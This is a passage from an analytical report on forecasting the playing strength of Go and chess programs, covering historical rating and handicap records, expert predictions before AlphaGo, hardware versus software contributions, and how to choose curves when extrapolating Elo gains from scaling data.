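Results on randomly generated problems were mixed. For each problem type, Grace compared the time needed for a relatively quick problem (the 25th percentile) and a relatively slow one (the 75th). At the 25th percentile, the types that had taken less than a second became 57% slower over two years, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds needed about an eighth of their former time. This pattern disappeared at the 75th percentile, where the slowest types improved less than the middle group, which contained only four types.

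Developers may have had more reason to work on hard problems, since few users care about saving half of a hundredth of a second. Fixed overhead, such as the time taken to read in the problem, may also limit how much faster an easy problem can be solved. Grace infers that if progress is faster on hard problems, it should slow down on any one problem as that problem becomes easy. Diminishing returns on individual problems are therefore compatible with faster progress at the hard end.

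A time limit can hide progress. Grace reproduces historical records in which one problem, from a collection chosen to show how fast solvers had improved, was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994, 1996 and 1998. In 2001 a solver finished it in 2.9 seconds. A forecaster with only the first three results would have seen no improvement. Similarly, a chess program that loses every game in a match may have improved without the score showing it.

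Chess programs can also gain more as they leave the weak end. *Useful data* lists Stockfish's gain in points from each extra ply of search. The gain averaged 116 points per ply from two plies to five, and 165 from five to ten. A forecast from the first range would have placed the ten-ply version about 245 points too low. The average fell to 77 from ten plies to eighteen (own arithmetic). Each later ply in Stockfish requires searching fewer extra positions than a ply in an older brute-force program, so the gain per ply can't be compared directly with Newborn's rule.

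### Which causes apply to other programs?

The seki and two-group failures occur in programs whose playouts lack the relevant Go knowledge, and Zen had overcome most of them by 2013. But any program that searches with an imperfect evaluation may have errors that more search corrects slowly or not at all. A forecaster can't assume, though, that another program has the same errors or that its gains will slow at the same level.

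Opponents matter in every game, but the size of the effect differs between programs. Coulom's figure was a half and MoGo's was three-quarters, so forecasters have to measure the effect for each program.

Draws are a problem for chess but rarely for Go, so they can't explain why MoGo's gain fell. The flattening of a chess curve is therefore not a good basis for forecasting Go. Perfect play limits strength in both games, but on the 19×19 board that limit may be far above the programs and people being measured.

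Ratings alone don't show which of these causes applies to Stockfish 8. The last doubling of its time in hippke's ladder added 14 points. The version with more time may have played only slightly better moves, or it may have won every decisive game while 96% of games ended in draws (own arithmetic). A forecaster would need the numbers of wins, draws and losses to tell which.

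## What did the yearly rating records of Go and chess predict?

Most people who forecast Go strength worked from a yearly record of the best programs and the handicap stones those programs needed against strong players, rather than from a ladder of test matches. A straight line in ranks drawn through that record in 2000 reaches top professional level in about 2014, and one drawn in 2013 reaches it in 2016 (own arithmetic). Both dates are close to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. But the programs spent years well below the lines, and other reasonable ways of drawing the lines give quite different dates.

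### From seventeen stones to eleven

From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation sponsored a yearly tournament for Go programs. The winner could then play trainee professionals, usually teenagers of about amateur 6 dan, for extra prizes. There was one prize for each handicap, and a program normally had to win two games out of three to get it. The results are in Nick Wedd's list of games between people and programs on computer-go.info.

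| Year | Program | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 stones | won 3–0 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 stones | lost 0–3 |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 stones | lost 1–2 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 stones | lost 0–3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 stones | won 2–1 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 stones | won 2–1 |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 stones | lost 0–3 |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 stones | won 2–1 |
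| 1998–2000 | three different programs | 9 stones | lost 0–3 each year |

Grace puts the progress at a bit under one stone a year and calls it jumpy. The record improved by four stones in 1995 and didn't move from 1997 to 2000. The prizes were set two stones apart, which made the record look jumpier than the programs' real progress. Luck also affected the timing. A program with an even chance in each game wins a three-game match half the time, so Handtalk's 2–1 wins could easily have come a year earlier or later.

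The results also depended on how well the opponents knew the program. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur, gave Handtalk 17 stones and won, even though the Ing games had put Handtalk near his own rank. He had played it many times to learn its weaknesses, and his commercial copy may have been weaker than the tournament version. Wedd thinks that practice against one program can be worth nine stones or more. A forecaster who started from Gailly's game instead of the Ing challenges would have placed Handtalk about sixteen ranks lower (own arithmetic).

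### Flat years and fast years

Wedd writes on computer-go.info that faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs used the extra power to search deeper, but Go programs couldn't use it effectively. No program improved on Handtalk's 11-stone handicap in the public games he lists from those years. In 2005 The Many Faces of Go beat a nervous 13-year-old of about 6 dan with 15 stones, a handicap at which Handtalk had won ten years earlier.

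Monte Carlo tree search, which could use many processors at once, arrived in 2006. The lowest handicap at which a program had beaten a professional then fell from nine stones in August 2008 to seven in December, six in February 2009, five in August 2011 and four in March 2012, when Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan professional. By Wedd's conversion of professional ranks and handicaps, MoGo's nine-stone win corresponds to about 1 kyu and Zen's four-stone win to between 5 and 6 dan, a gain of more than five ranks in under four years (own arithmetic).

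A record of best wins overstates the programs' strength because it leaves out the losses. MoGo's opponent in the nine-stone game, Myungwan Kim, gave it only seven stones a month later and won both games. Another professional beat Zen at four stones in June 2012.

Ranks on the KGS server are based on many more games. A blog post, *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, lists the account Zen19 at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. That is 1.3 ranks a year. Grace, using monthly averages, puts the same account's progress at close to one rank a year. According to the post, there was no principled reason to expect Zen19 to stop improving. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that Zen also reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012, in games with 15 seconds a move.

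Some of Zen's gain came from hardware. It ran on eight cores at events in 2009 and on 26 in 2011. If its KGS accounts used the same machines, the number of cores doubled about 1.7 times, which would add about 170 Elo points at the usual 100 per doubling. The climb from 1 to 5 dan is about 490 points by the current European formula, so the extra cores would account for about a third of it (own arithmetic).

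Progress then slowed. In February 2016 a version of Zen still received a four-stone handicap when it beat an 8 dan professional. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur, won even matches 3–1 against Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015. In the March 2016 review *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage also notes a slowdown in the highest KGS ranks. The slowdown ended when programmers added neural networks. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, and Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three ranks within a few months to reach 5 dan.

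By then AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and three-time European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind kept the match secret until January 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017.

### Top ratings on the large and small boards

Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, plotted the highest ratings on the CGOS server in *CGOS max rating graph* (2020). He describes slow progress on 9×9 and 19×19 boards from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump on 19×19 after deep learning arrived in 2016. Further improvement on 9×9 looked very hard.

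The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph has no ratings from most of the slow years, and the 19×19 jump includes any progress programs made during the gap. The time limit on 19×19 also fell from 20 to 15 minutes. On 9×9 the komi changed from 7.5 points to 7, which makes tied games possible and may hold the top ratings closer together.

A forecaster who followed only 9×9 Go would have expected professional-level play on the 19×19 board much too early. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes how Fuego got the 9 dan professional Chun-Hsun Chou into serious trouble in August 2009. According to Wedd's list, Fuego and Chou each won one of their two even games on 9×9. At the same event, Chou gave Zen and MoGo seven handicap stones each on 19×19 and beat both.

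Even on 9×9, programs were still behind professionals after winning a game against a top one. Zen lost all ten of its even 9×9 games against five professionals in November 2012 and February 2014. On 7×7, MoGo won all 20 of its games against professionals in 2011. Programs did well earlier on smaller boards and had less room left to improve there.

### Lines drawn in 2000 and 2013

To extend the record, a forecaster needs a starting point, a rate and a target. The target here is professional 9 dan, which Wedd's conversions, used again here, treat as equal to amateur 9 dan. By the same conversions, Handtalk's win at 11 stones puts it between 5 and 6 kyu at the end of 1997, 13½ ranks below the target.

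The best evidence for 2013 is a pair of games played in March. Yoshio Ishida, a 9 dan professional, gave four stones to both Crazy Stone and Zen, losing to Crazy Stone and beating Zen. These results put the leading programs at about 5½ dan, 3½ ranks short of 9 dan. All the results in the table were calculated for this report.

| Line drawn in | Method | Rate per year | Reaches 9 dan in |
|---|---|---|---|
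| 2000 | First to last Ing prize, 1991–1997 | 1 rank | 2011 |
| 2000 | Best fit to all nine challenge years | 0.86 rank | 2014 |
| 2000 | Six stones in nine years, from late 2000 | 0.67 rank | 2021 |
| 2013 | Grace's rate for Zen19, in ranks | 1 rank | 2016 |
| 2013 | Grace's rate for Zen19, in Elo | 123 points | 2019 |
| 2013 | Zen19's ranks from 2009 to 2012 | 1.33 ranks | 2015 |
| 2013 | The same ranks, in Elo | 164 points | 2017 |

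The best fit assumes that a program's true handicap each year lay halfway between the last prize won and the next one on offer. The three lines from 2000 use the same matches, but their predicted dates differ by ten years, mainly because they treat the three failures at nine stones differently. The dates also depend on how strong the opponents were. Wedd lists Goliath's opponents in 1991 as 5 dans. If they were a rank weaker than Handtalk's in 1997, the programs gained seven ranks in those six years instead of six, and the earliest predicted date becomes 2009.

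The Elo lines from 2013 give dates two or three years later than the corresponding rank lines because a rank spans more Elo points among stronger players. By the current European formula, a rank spanned an average of 123 Elo points between 1 and 5 dan, where Zen19 had made its progress, but 218 between 5½ and 9 dan. A program that kept gaining 123 points a year would climb the last ranks at little more than half its earlier pace. Only the 1998 version of the formula existed in 2013. If the number of Elo points per rank is held constant above 7 dan, that version moves the 2019 forecast to 2017 (own arithmetic).

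Several of these lines came close to predicting the dates of AlphaGo's wins, 2016 and 2017, but they fit the years in between poorly. The best fit from 2000 puts the leading program a little above 4 dan in August 2008, when MoGo, running on a supercomputer, was somewhere between 1 kyu and 2 dan. The line from 2013 in ranks puts it above 8 dan in late 2015, the year in which Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur, beat Zen. Both lines came close to the right date because two new methods, Monte Carlo search and neural networks, made up for the years of slow progress.

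Updating the trend line just before AlphaGo became public would have made the forecast less accurate. Zen took nearly four years to go from 6 to 7 dan on KGS, and at that rate the last two ranks would have taken until about 2023 (own arithmetic).

### What people predicted

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, based his forecast on hardware speed rather than extrapolating from Go programs. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a world-champion-level machine could be built within ten years by brute force, the method that had worked in chess. He expected a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Better chips, running 480 of them in parallel, and ten years of hardware progress would each supply a factor of 100. Such a machine could search Go 12 plies deep and work out which groups of stones were alive at the end of each line. Hsu reasoned that it should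 beat any human if top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players.

Hsu's date was right, but AlphaGo did not work that way. His calculation needed null-move pruning, a shortcut that lets one side pass and abandons the line if a shallower search shows that side still doing well. With about 200 moves available each turn, ordinary pruning leaves 200⁶ positions in a 12-ply search, and null-move pruning leaves about 200³. This cuts the number of positions by a factor of eight million, which is more than the whole gain in speed (own arithmetic).

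In *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, Shriver (2007) asked other Go programmers what they thought of Hsu's article. Don Dailey doubted that null-move pruning could work in Go, where threats are often indirect and distant. Erik van der Werf had tried it, and his program searched a much smaller tree but consistently played worse. Another member quoted Hsu's hunch that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role in beating the best players on 19×19. Dailey thought they were the most likely way forward, and AlphaGo later combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks.

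Rémi Coulom was far more pessimistic about hardware. In *Go questions*, he expected Crazy Stone to lose to professionals even if it ran a million times faster, and concluded that "We need better algorithms". He gave the handicap against professionals at the time as about five stones, which he equated with more than 1,000 Elo points. Based on that handicap, the post probably dates from 2011 or 2012.

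His view follows from his own figures. A millionfold speed-up is about 20 doublings. Each doubling adds 100 points against other programs and half that or less against people, so 20 doublings would add at most 1,000 points against people, even if the gain never shrinks (own arithmetic). Nobody has tested the claim, because the programs that beat professionals had changed their algorithms. Brundage reports that Coulom told *Wired* magazine that a win over a professional was about a decade or more away. The win came much sooner.

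In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reported that Zen ranked 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and put the rate of improvement at about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, programs "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". That means about 2022 counting from the data, or 2024 counting from the book's publication.

Bostrom's rate of improvement was reasonable, but he seems to have overestimated the distance. He doesn't give his calculation, but he may have counted each professional grade as a full rank. That would put professional 9 dan about nine ranks above amateur 6 dan, which would explain the decade he predicted. By Wedd's conversion the distance is three ranks, and the same rate from the same starting year gives 2015 (own arithmetic).

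Two other forecasts came closer. Brundage reports that Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage argues from these examples that AlphaGo's win surprised people partly because few had made a careful forecast. Experts disagreed, and a handful of remembered predictions isn't enough to tell which forecasting method is best.

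### Did hardware produce AlphaGo's jump?

Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's apparent leap came from computing resources that earlier Go programs never had. DeepMind had tested the same program on different machines at two seconds a move. AlphaGo was rated about 2200 with 48 processors and one graphics processor, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, but well over 3000 with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors. The largest cluster Brundage could find used by any ordinary rival had about 36 processors.

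Those figures imply at least 150 points per doubling of processors, or about 100 per doubling of graphics processors (own arithmetic). Effort and data had also increased. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most rival programs were the work of one or two people. It also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from KGS. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may not have been far ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, effort and data, though he thought the algorithms had probably contributed something.

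Hardware is unlikely to explain most of AlphaGo's lead over other programs. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that AlphaGo, running on one machine, won all but one of 500 games against the leading programs, and beat them even after giving them four free moves. One loss in 500 means a lead of at least 780 Elo points with 95% confidence. At 100 points per doubling, AlphaGo would have needed more than 200 times its rivals' computing power to gain that lead from hardware alone (own arithmetic), but it had 48 processors and eight graphics processors.

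AlphaGo with one graphics processor was barely ahead, so Brundage could argue that the other seven must have supplied most of the lead. But Crazy Stone could not have gained in the same way, because it had no neural networks to run on such chips. Graphics processors also weren't enough by themselves. The largest version of darkforest used 64 of them, eight times as many as AlphaGo's single machine, and held 5 dan on KGS. Brundage himself points out that AlphaGo's networks outplayed all earlier programs without any tree search.

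Wedd's list includes two games that Zen won against the professional Yongil Ha at the same festival, both at 30 seconds a move. In November 2012 Zen received four handicap stones and ran on a home-made network with 30 cores. In 2016 it won an even game using only seven threads and one graphics card. Two games are weak evidence, but a gain of about four stones on such modest hardware is consistent with a large contribution from better software.

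The hardware and the algorithm can't be credited separately, because AlphaGo's neural networks let it use graphics processors to play better. Similarly, Monte Carlo search had made ordinary processors useful again in 2006. Brundage's point about effort is stronger. Anyone extending the trend in 2013 was assuming that roughly the same small teams would continue the work, and nobody could have predicted DeepMind's project from the ranks. However, game AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

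Brundage also made a forecast for the Lee Sedol match. He extrapolated the relation between graphics processors and Elo to about five minutes of thinking per move, which put AlphaGo at roughly 3500 points, Lee's level. He warned that the returns to hardware might not stay the same at higher levels. AlphaGo won 4–1, but DeepMind had also improved the program since October, so the match did not test his extrapolation.

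### Fifty points a year in chess

The best chess programs on the Swedish list gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007, and Grace describes the rise as fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on that list and Kasparov, then the highest-rated person, was rated 2851.

Early chess data would have predicted this date well. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. Starting from 800 points in 1957, an often-repeated figure with no clear source, that rate reaches Kasparov's 2851 in 2008 by this report's own arithmetic, two years late. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov much earlier, but on special hardware that the Swedish list did not cover. The forecast for Deep Thought's successor, which assumed a constant gain per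 ply, was much less accurate than the extrapolation from Coles's constant gain per year.

The Swedish list's jump in 2008 reflected both new hardware and a new version of Rybka. Two other lists show a large jump at about the same time without any change of hardware, so Rybka's improvement was real. The Swedish jump was roughly 120 points bigger, which is how much the average program gained from the new machines.

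Between 2008 and 2012, the top Swedish ratings fell as often as they rose. A forecaster using only those four years would have thought progress had ended. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Extending the old rate of 50 points a year from Rybka's 2902 in 2006 gives about 3600 (own arithmetic), which is within 50 points of the actual rating after fourteen years, despite the jump and the flat stretch.

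### How the yearly line stays straight

If each doubling of computing power adds fewer points to a strong program, steady yearly progress needs an explanation. The points gained in a year have two parts:

yearly gain = doublings per year × gain per doubling + gain from better software.

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power for chess grew by 38% a year, which is 0.46 doublings. At that rate, if a doubling adds 70 rating points, hardware contributes about 33 points a year, and software has to add 17 for a yearly gain of 50. If a doubling adds only 24 points, as it did for Stockfish 8 at the top of its ladder, hardware contributes 11 and software has to add 39 (own arithmetic). The rating graph is the same straight line in both cases. If a doubling adds only 24 points and software still adds 17 a year, the yearly gain drops below 30.

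Faster growth in computing power can also keep the line straight for a while. In 2008, the Swedish testers' new machines supplied three doublings at once. A new method can also raise the gain per doubling, as Monte Carlo search and neural networks did in Go. Between about 2000 and 2006, Go programs had more computing power every year, but the gain per doubling was close to zero and the handicap record did not improve.

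The yearly record also compares programs on the machines of their own time. Developers tune each new program for current hardware and drop ideas that no longer help. A ladder tests one program at speeds further and further from those it was built for, so the program's gains can shrink while the yearly record keeps rising.

A trend line plotted against years therefore can't be used to estimate how much computing power a goal requires. At 50 points a year, a chess program 500 points short of its target needs ten years to reach it. Computing power grows about 25-fold in that time, but running the same software on a machine 25 times as fast today would add only about 325 points at 70 per doubling, or about 110 at 24 per doubling (own arithmetic).

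## Which curve should be fitted to strength measurements?

A forecast needs a functional form, the type of curve assumed to link strength with effort. Most forecasters in the earlier examples extended a straight line, but other curves can fit the same measurements just as closely and give very different predictions. From three ratings at the weak end of the Stockfish 8 ladder, a straight line predicts 4,240 points six doublings later, while a quadratic curve predicts 2,161 (own arithmetic).

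### Three candidate curves

In the formulas below, R is the program's rating and x is the number of doublings of effort since the first measurement. A straight line has the form

R = a + b·x.

The gain per doubling, b, is the same at every level. Because x is a logarithm of effort, papers often call this form log-linear and give its slope per tenfold increase in effort (3.32 doublings).

A quadratic curve adds one term:

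R = a + b·x + c·x².

If c is negative, the gain shrinks by the same number of points with each doubling. The gain eventually drops below zero, and from then on the curve predicts that extra effort makes the program weaker.

The third curve levels off at a ceiling, L:

R = L − (L − a)·q^x.

Here q lies between 0 and 1, and each doubling closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling. With q = 0.7, a program 1,000 points below the ceiling gains 300 points from the next doubling and 210 from the one after.

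The line has two adjustable numbers and the other curves have three. If three ratings are measured at even intervals and the gains shrink, a quadratic and a curve with a ceiling can both pass exactly through them, so a perfect fit to three points is no evidence for either curve.

### A straight line in Elo is a power law in strength

Elo ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength γ. Player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ), so a player with three times the opponent's strength scores 75%. An Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale:

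R = 400 × log10(γ), or γ = 10^(R/400).

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of effort implies a power law for playing strength. If a program gains B Elo points from every tenfold increase in effort C, its strength is proportional to C^(B/400). A gain of 100 points per doubling is 332 per tenfold increase, so the exponent is about 0.83. Each doubling of effort then multiplies strength by 2^0.83, or 1.78, and a player with 1.78 times the opponent's strength scores 64%.

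Thompson and colleagues find that steady gains in chess and Go take exponentially more computing power, and they contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume. The contrast depends on measuring strength in Elo points. If strength is measured on the Bradley–Terry scale instead, their finding is also a power law.

On this scale, a flattening curve has a falling exponent. Stockfish 8's exponent was about 1.87 over the bottom four doublings of its ladder and 0.20 over the top four (own calculation), so a power law with a single exponent can't describe both.

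A straight line is still a common first choice. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits one to programs that learn tasks without an opponent, using Elo ratings from simulated two-player games. It uses a log-linear form because Elo is already logarithmic. That is a good reason to try a line first, but it doesn't show that the slope will stay the same beyond the measured range.

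### Three points from Stockfish 8

The ladder in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* covers twelve doublings, enough to test all three curves. Suppose a forecaster knows only that Stockfish 8 was rated 1903 at the bottom of the ladder, 2716 after three doublings and 3030 after six. The table shows the fitted curves and their predictions, all calculated for this report.

| Curve | Fitted formula | After 9 doublings | After 12 doublings | Error at 12 |
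|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (least squares) | 1986 + 188x | 3,677 | 4,240 | +938 |
| Quadratic | 1903 + 354x − 27.7x² | 2,845 | 2,161 | −1,141 |
| Approach to a ceiling | 3228 − 1325 × 0.728^x | 3,151 | 3,198 | −104 |
| Measured | – | 3,240 | 3,302 | – |

The forecaster could have ruled out the straight line before making any prediction, because Stockfish gained 813 points from the first three doublings and 314 from the next three. The difference between these gains has a standard error of about 30 points (own arithmetic). The quadratic and the curve with a ceiling both pass through all three measurements, yet their predictions differ by more than 1,000 points. The quadratic peaks at about 3,030 points after six and a half doublings, just beyond the last measurement, and then falls.

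More measurements from the weak end don't settle which curve to use. When fitted to all seven ratings from zero to six doublings, the quadratic is typically off by 26 points and the curve with a ceiling by 27. But the quadratic predicts about 2,500 points after twelve doublings, while the curve with a ceiling predicts about 3,300, almost exactly the measured rating (own arithmetic). Quoting 26 or 27 points as the error of either forecast would therefore hide an uncertainty of hundreds of points.

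A forecaster may sensibly reject the quadratic because other evidence shows that more search rarely makes a chess program weaker. This reason is independent of how well the curve fits the ratings.

The best curve also depends on the question. If a forecaster wants to estimate how much effort Stockfish 8 needs to reach 3,302, the three-point line gives seven doublings, which is too low by a factor of about 32. The three-point curve with a ceiling came closest in rating points, but it can't be used to estimate this effort because it levels off at 3,228, implying that Stockfish can never reach 3,302. Stockfish passed 3,228 after nine doublings and was still improving after twelve (own arithmetic).

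### The best curve here may not be the best elsewhere

Some curves keep flattening without ever reaching a ceiling. One example is

R = a + b·ln(1 + x/k),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Fitted to the same three Stockfish ratings, it predicts 3,374 points after twelve doublings, an error of 72. That is slightly better than the curve with a ceiling, although the two disagree about whether a ceiling exists. After 24 doublings, they would be about 500 points apart (own arithmetic).

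MoGo's ratings on the 9×9 board provide a second test. The forecaster knows only that MoGo is rated 688 at 128 playouts per move, 1554 at 1,024 and 2058 at 8,192, and has to predict its rating at 4.2 million, fifteen doublings above 128.

| Curve | Stockfish 8 after 12 doublings | MoGo after 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4,240 | 4,173 |
| Quadratic | 2,161 | 1,398 |
| Approach to a ceiling | 3,198 | 2,621 |
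| Slowing without a ceiling | 3,374 | 2,917 |
| Measured | 3,302 | 2,959 |

For MoGo, the curve with a ceiling predicts a rating 338 points too low, and its ceiling of 2,760 is below the rating MoGo reached. The curve without a ceiling is off by only 42 points (own arithmetic). The second curve does well in both tests, but it is easy to find a curve that works once the answer is known. A forecaster with only the three weak-end ratings would have had no particular reason to choose this one.

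Both tests use ratings from games played mostly between versions of one program. Taken alone, MoGo's nearly constant gains against GNU Go would have favoured the straight line. A curve that fits the chess program Stockfish may also be wrong for Go, where draws are rare.

### Hex, from random to perfect play

Jones could study the whole curve because programs can reach perfect play in the game he used. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training a neural network through games against itself using tree search. The smallest network had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated each through matches of 1,024 games against the others.

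For every amount of training computation, Jones took the best rating that any network had achieved. On each board size, these ratings are flat at first, at the level of random play. They then rise in a nearly straight line and level off at perfect play, which he set at zero. He summarized all seven boards in one formula:

R = 510 × log10(C) − 430n − 4400, but never below 570 − 270n or above 0.

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and n is the width of the board. Jones rounds the slope to 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in C, which is about 150 per doubling. Each step up in board width multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

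By this formula, the straight section on the 9×9 board covers about 1,860 points and twelve doublings (own arithmetic). A forecaster with data from anywhere in that section would be right to use a line up to the section's end, but the data wouldn't show where that end is. Extending the line from 10^16 to 10^17 operations would put the program 400 points above perfect play. That rating implies a 91% score against a perfect player, but nobody can score more than half against one when both sides play each colour equally often.

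Jones first tried fitting a straight line to the full range, but the flat parts at both ends distorted its estimate of the slope. An S-shaped curve fitted much better. His final formula, which has sharp corners, fitted equally well, and he chose it because its parameters were easier to interpret. So even data from random to perfect play didn't single out one form. The choice mattered little to Jones because both curves have to level off at the same known ceiling, but a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't assume the choice matters so little.

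Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and predicted the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell roughly exponentially as he added more board sizes to the fit. This is encouraging evidence for extrapolation, but he extrapolated across board sizes rather than playing strength. His data for every small board ran from random to perfect play, so he already knew the shape of the curve. A Go forecaster with only weak-end ratings lacks that information. Go may also behave differently, since MoGo's 19×19 curve was not a shifted copy of its 9×9 curve, and Jones thought the smooth pattern might be peculiar to Hex.

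The slope also depended somewhat on the opponents. Jones repeated the ratings with up to 64,000 games between each snapshot and a single top player. The results were noisier but had the same general shape, with a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase instead of 510.

Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. He compared this to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. That contest corresponds to an exponent of 1, but Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from his Hex results. At 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, the player with twice as much should win about 70% of games (my calculation), so the comparison is approximate.

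### Where the AlphaZero power laws break

Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained AlphaZero networks of different sizes and repeated every run six times. In both games, strength grew as a power of training computation with an exponent of 0.55, which we calculate to be 66 Elo points per doubling. When training time did not limit strength, it grew as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.88.

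The Connect Four and Pentago lines both flatten near perfect play. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros used a solver to find the ceiling and excluded networks within ten points of it from the fit. They also excluded the largest Pentago networks, which had come close to a nearly perfect player. These exclusions are reasonable because they had independent evidence of where the ceiling was. A Go or chess researcher who removed the flat part of a curve without such evidence would make almost any curve look straight.

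A check in Connect Four showed that the power law did not depend on rating the networks against each other. The networks were rated only through games involving versions of the solver weakened by different, controlled amounts of randomness. The exponent for network size was almost the same as when the networks were rated against each other.

The slope also depended on training time. Early in training, ratings already rose linearly with the logarithm of network size, but less steeply than later. An experimenter who stopped early would have found a line that fitted well but underestimated the rating gain from a larger network.

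Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, broke the pattern in another way. Small and medium-sized networks followed a power law, but the largest played worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros first suspected two causes. They might have presented the board to the network poorly, and they had not checked that each new version was better than the last before using it to generate more training games.

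Neumann and Gros returned to the problem two years later in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) and found the same reversal in checkers. Perfect play does not explain the reversal in Oware, because networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. In both games, captures steadily empty the board, so many games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks became better at judging these common endings but worse at judging openings, which matter more. Neumann and Gros consider this the likely explanation, although removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

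Playing strength can therefore rise and then fall as networks grow, even though a curve of that shape fails badly for search in Stockfish 8. But a quadratic fitted to small Oware networks would not have predicted the reversal, because ratings rose steadily and then changed direction abruptly.

In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros also extrapolated to Go by applying their rule for the best network size to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which were trained with much more computation. If the rule held, the two Go programs' networks were up to a hundred times too small for the computation used to train them. Neumann and Gros warn that the games and network designs differ. The Oware results suggest a much smaller shortfall, so the estimate depends on which small game the exponent was fitted to.

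### A flat stretch at the end of training

Whether a series appears to have levelled off can depend on how far apart the measurements are. Braun compared three late versions of the self-taught chess program, saved at training steps 900, 960 and 1020. With 64 searches per move, their ratings were 2331, 2335 and 2347. With 400 searches, they were 2710, 2714 and 2658.

A straight line could still fit these ratings, although they appear to show that training had stopped helping. If the steps took equal effort, going from 900 to 1020 is only 13% more training, or 0.18 of a doubling. At 100 points per doubling, the line predicts a gain of 18 points, close to the 16 measured with 64 searches. The 52-point fall with 400 searches has a standard error of about 38 points, so it doesn't rule out the line (own arithmetic). Braun concludes only that the returns were diminishing, not that further improvement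 was impossible.

### Chess and Go records since 1957

Thompson and colleagues fitted straight lines to historical programs rather than to one controlled ladder. Their chess data start with a novice-level program. For Go, they found very little information on the computers that early programs used, so they related ratings to computing power only from 1990 onward. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go, almost the same as the 242 in chess.

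The units differ, however. For most Go programs, Thompson and colleagues inferred a rank from the opponent and the handicap, then converted it to a rating at the European Go Federation's 100 points per rank. Their Go slope is about 2.5 ranks per tenfold increase, or three-quarters of a rank per doubling. Under the current European formula, three-quarters of a rank is about 50 Elo points at 6 kyu and 140 at 6 dan (own arithmetic).

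The Go data may also mix two scales. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135, far above the 3300 points at which the European formula breaks down, so that rating must come from another source. If the fit includes it, the strongest programs have Elo ratings while the others have ratings converted from ranks.

The regression leaves out much of the weak end because computing data from before 1990 are lacking. Programs were already past beginner level by 1990, and Goliath's 17-stone win in 1991 corresponds to about 12 kyu by Wedd's conversion (own arithmetic). The regression covers progress from about that level to beyond professional level. It can't show how much computing power beginner-level play required, or whether data from before 1990 would have predicted the later progress.

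Individual Go programs typically lie 396 points, or about four ranks, from the line, compared with 180 points in chess. At the line's slope, gaining 396 points takes about 40 times as much computing power. Thompson and colleagues estimate that computing power for Go grew by 95% a year, and at that rate a 40-fold increase takes more than five years (own arithmetic). Even if the slope describes the whole period reasonably well, it may be a poor guide to when a particular program will reach a particular level.

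Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves, using the logarithm of Elo instead of Elo. With this change, the share of variation explained by computing power fell from 88% to 80% in chess but rose from 49% to 63% in Go. The percentages for the two fits aren't strictly comparable, because one describes variation in Elo and the other describes variation in its logarithm.

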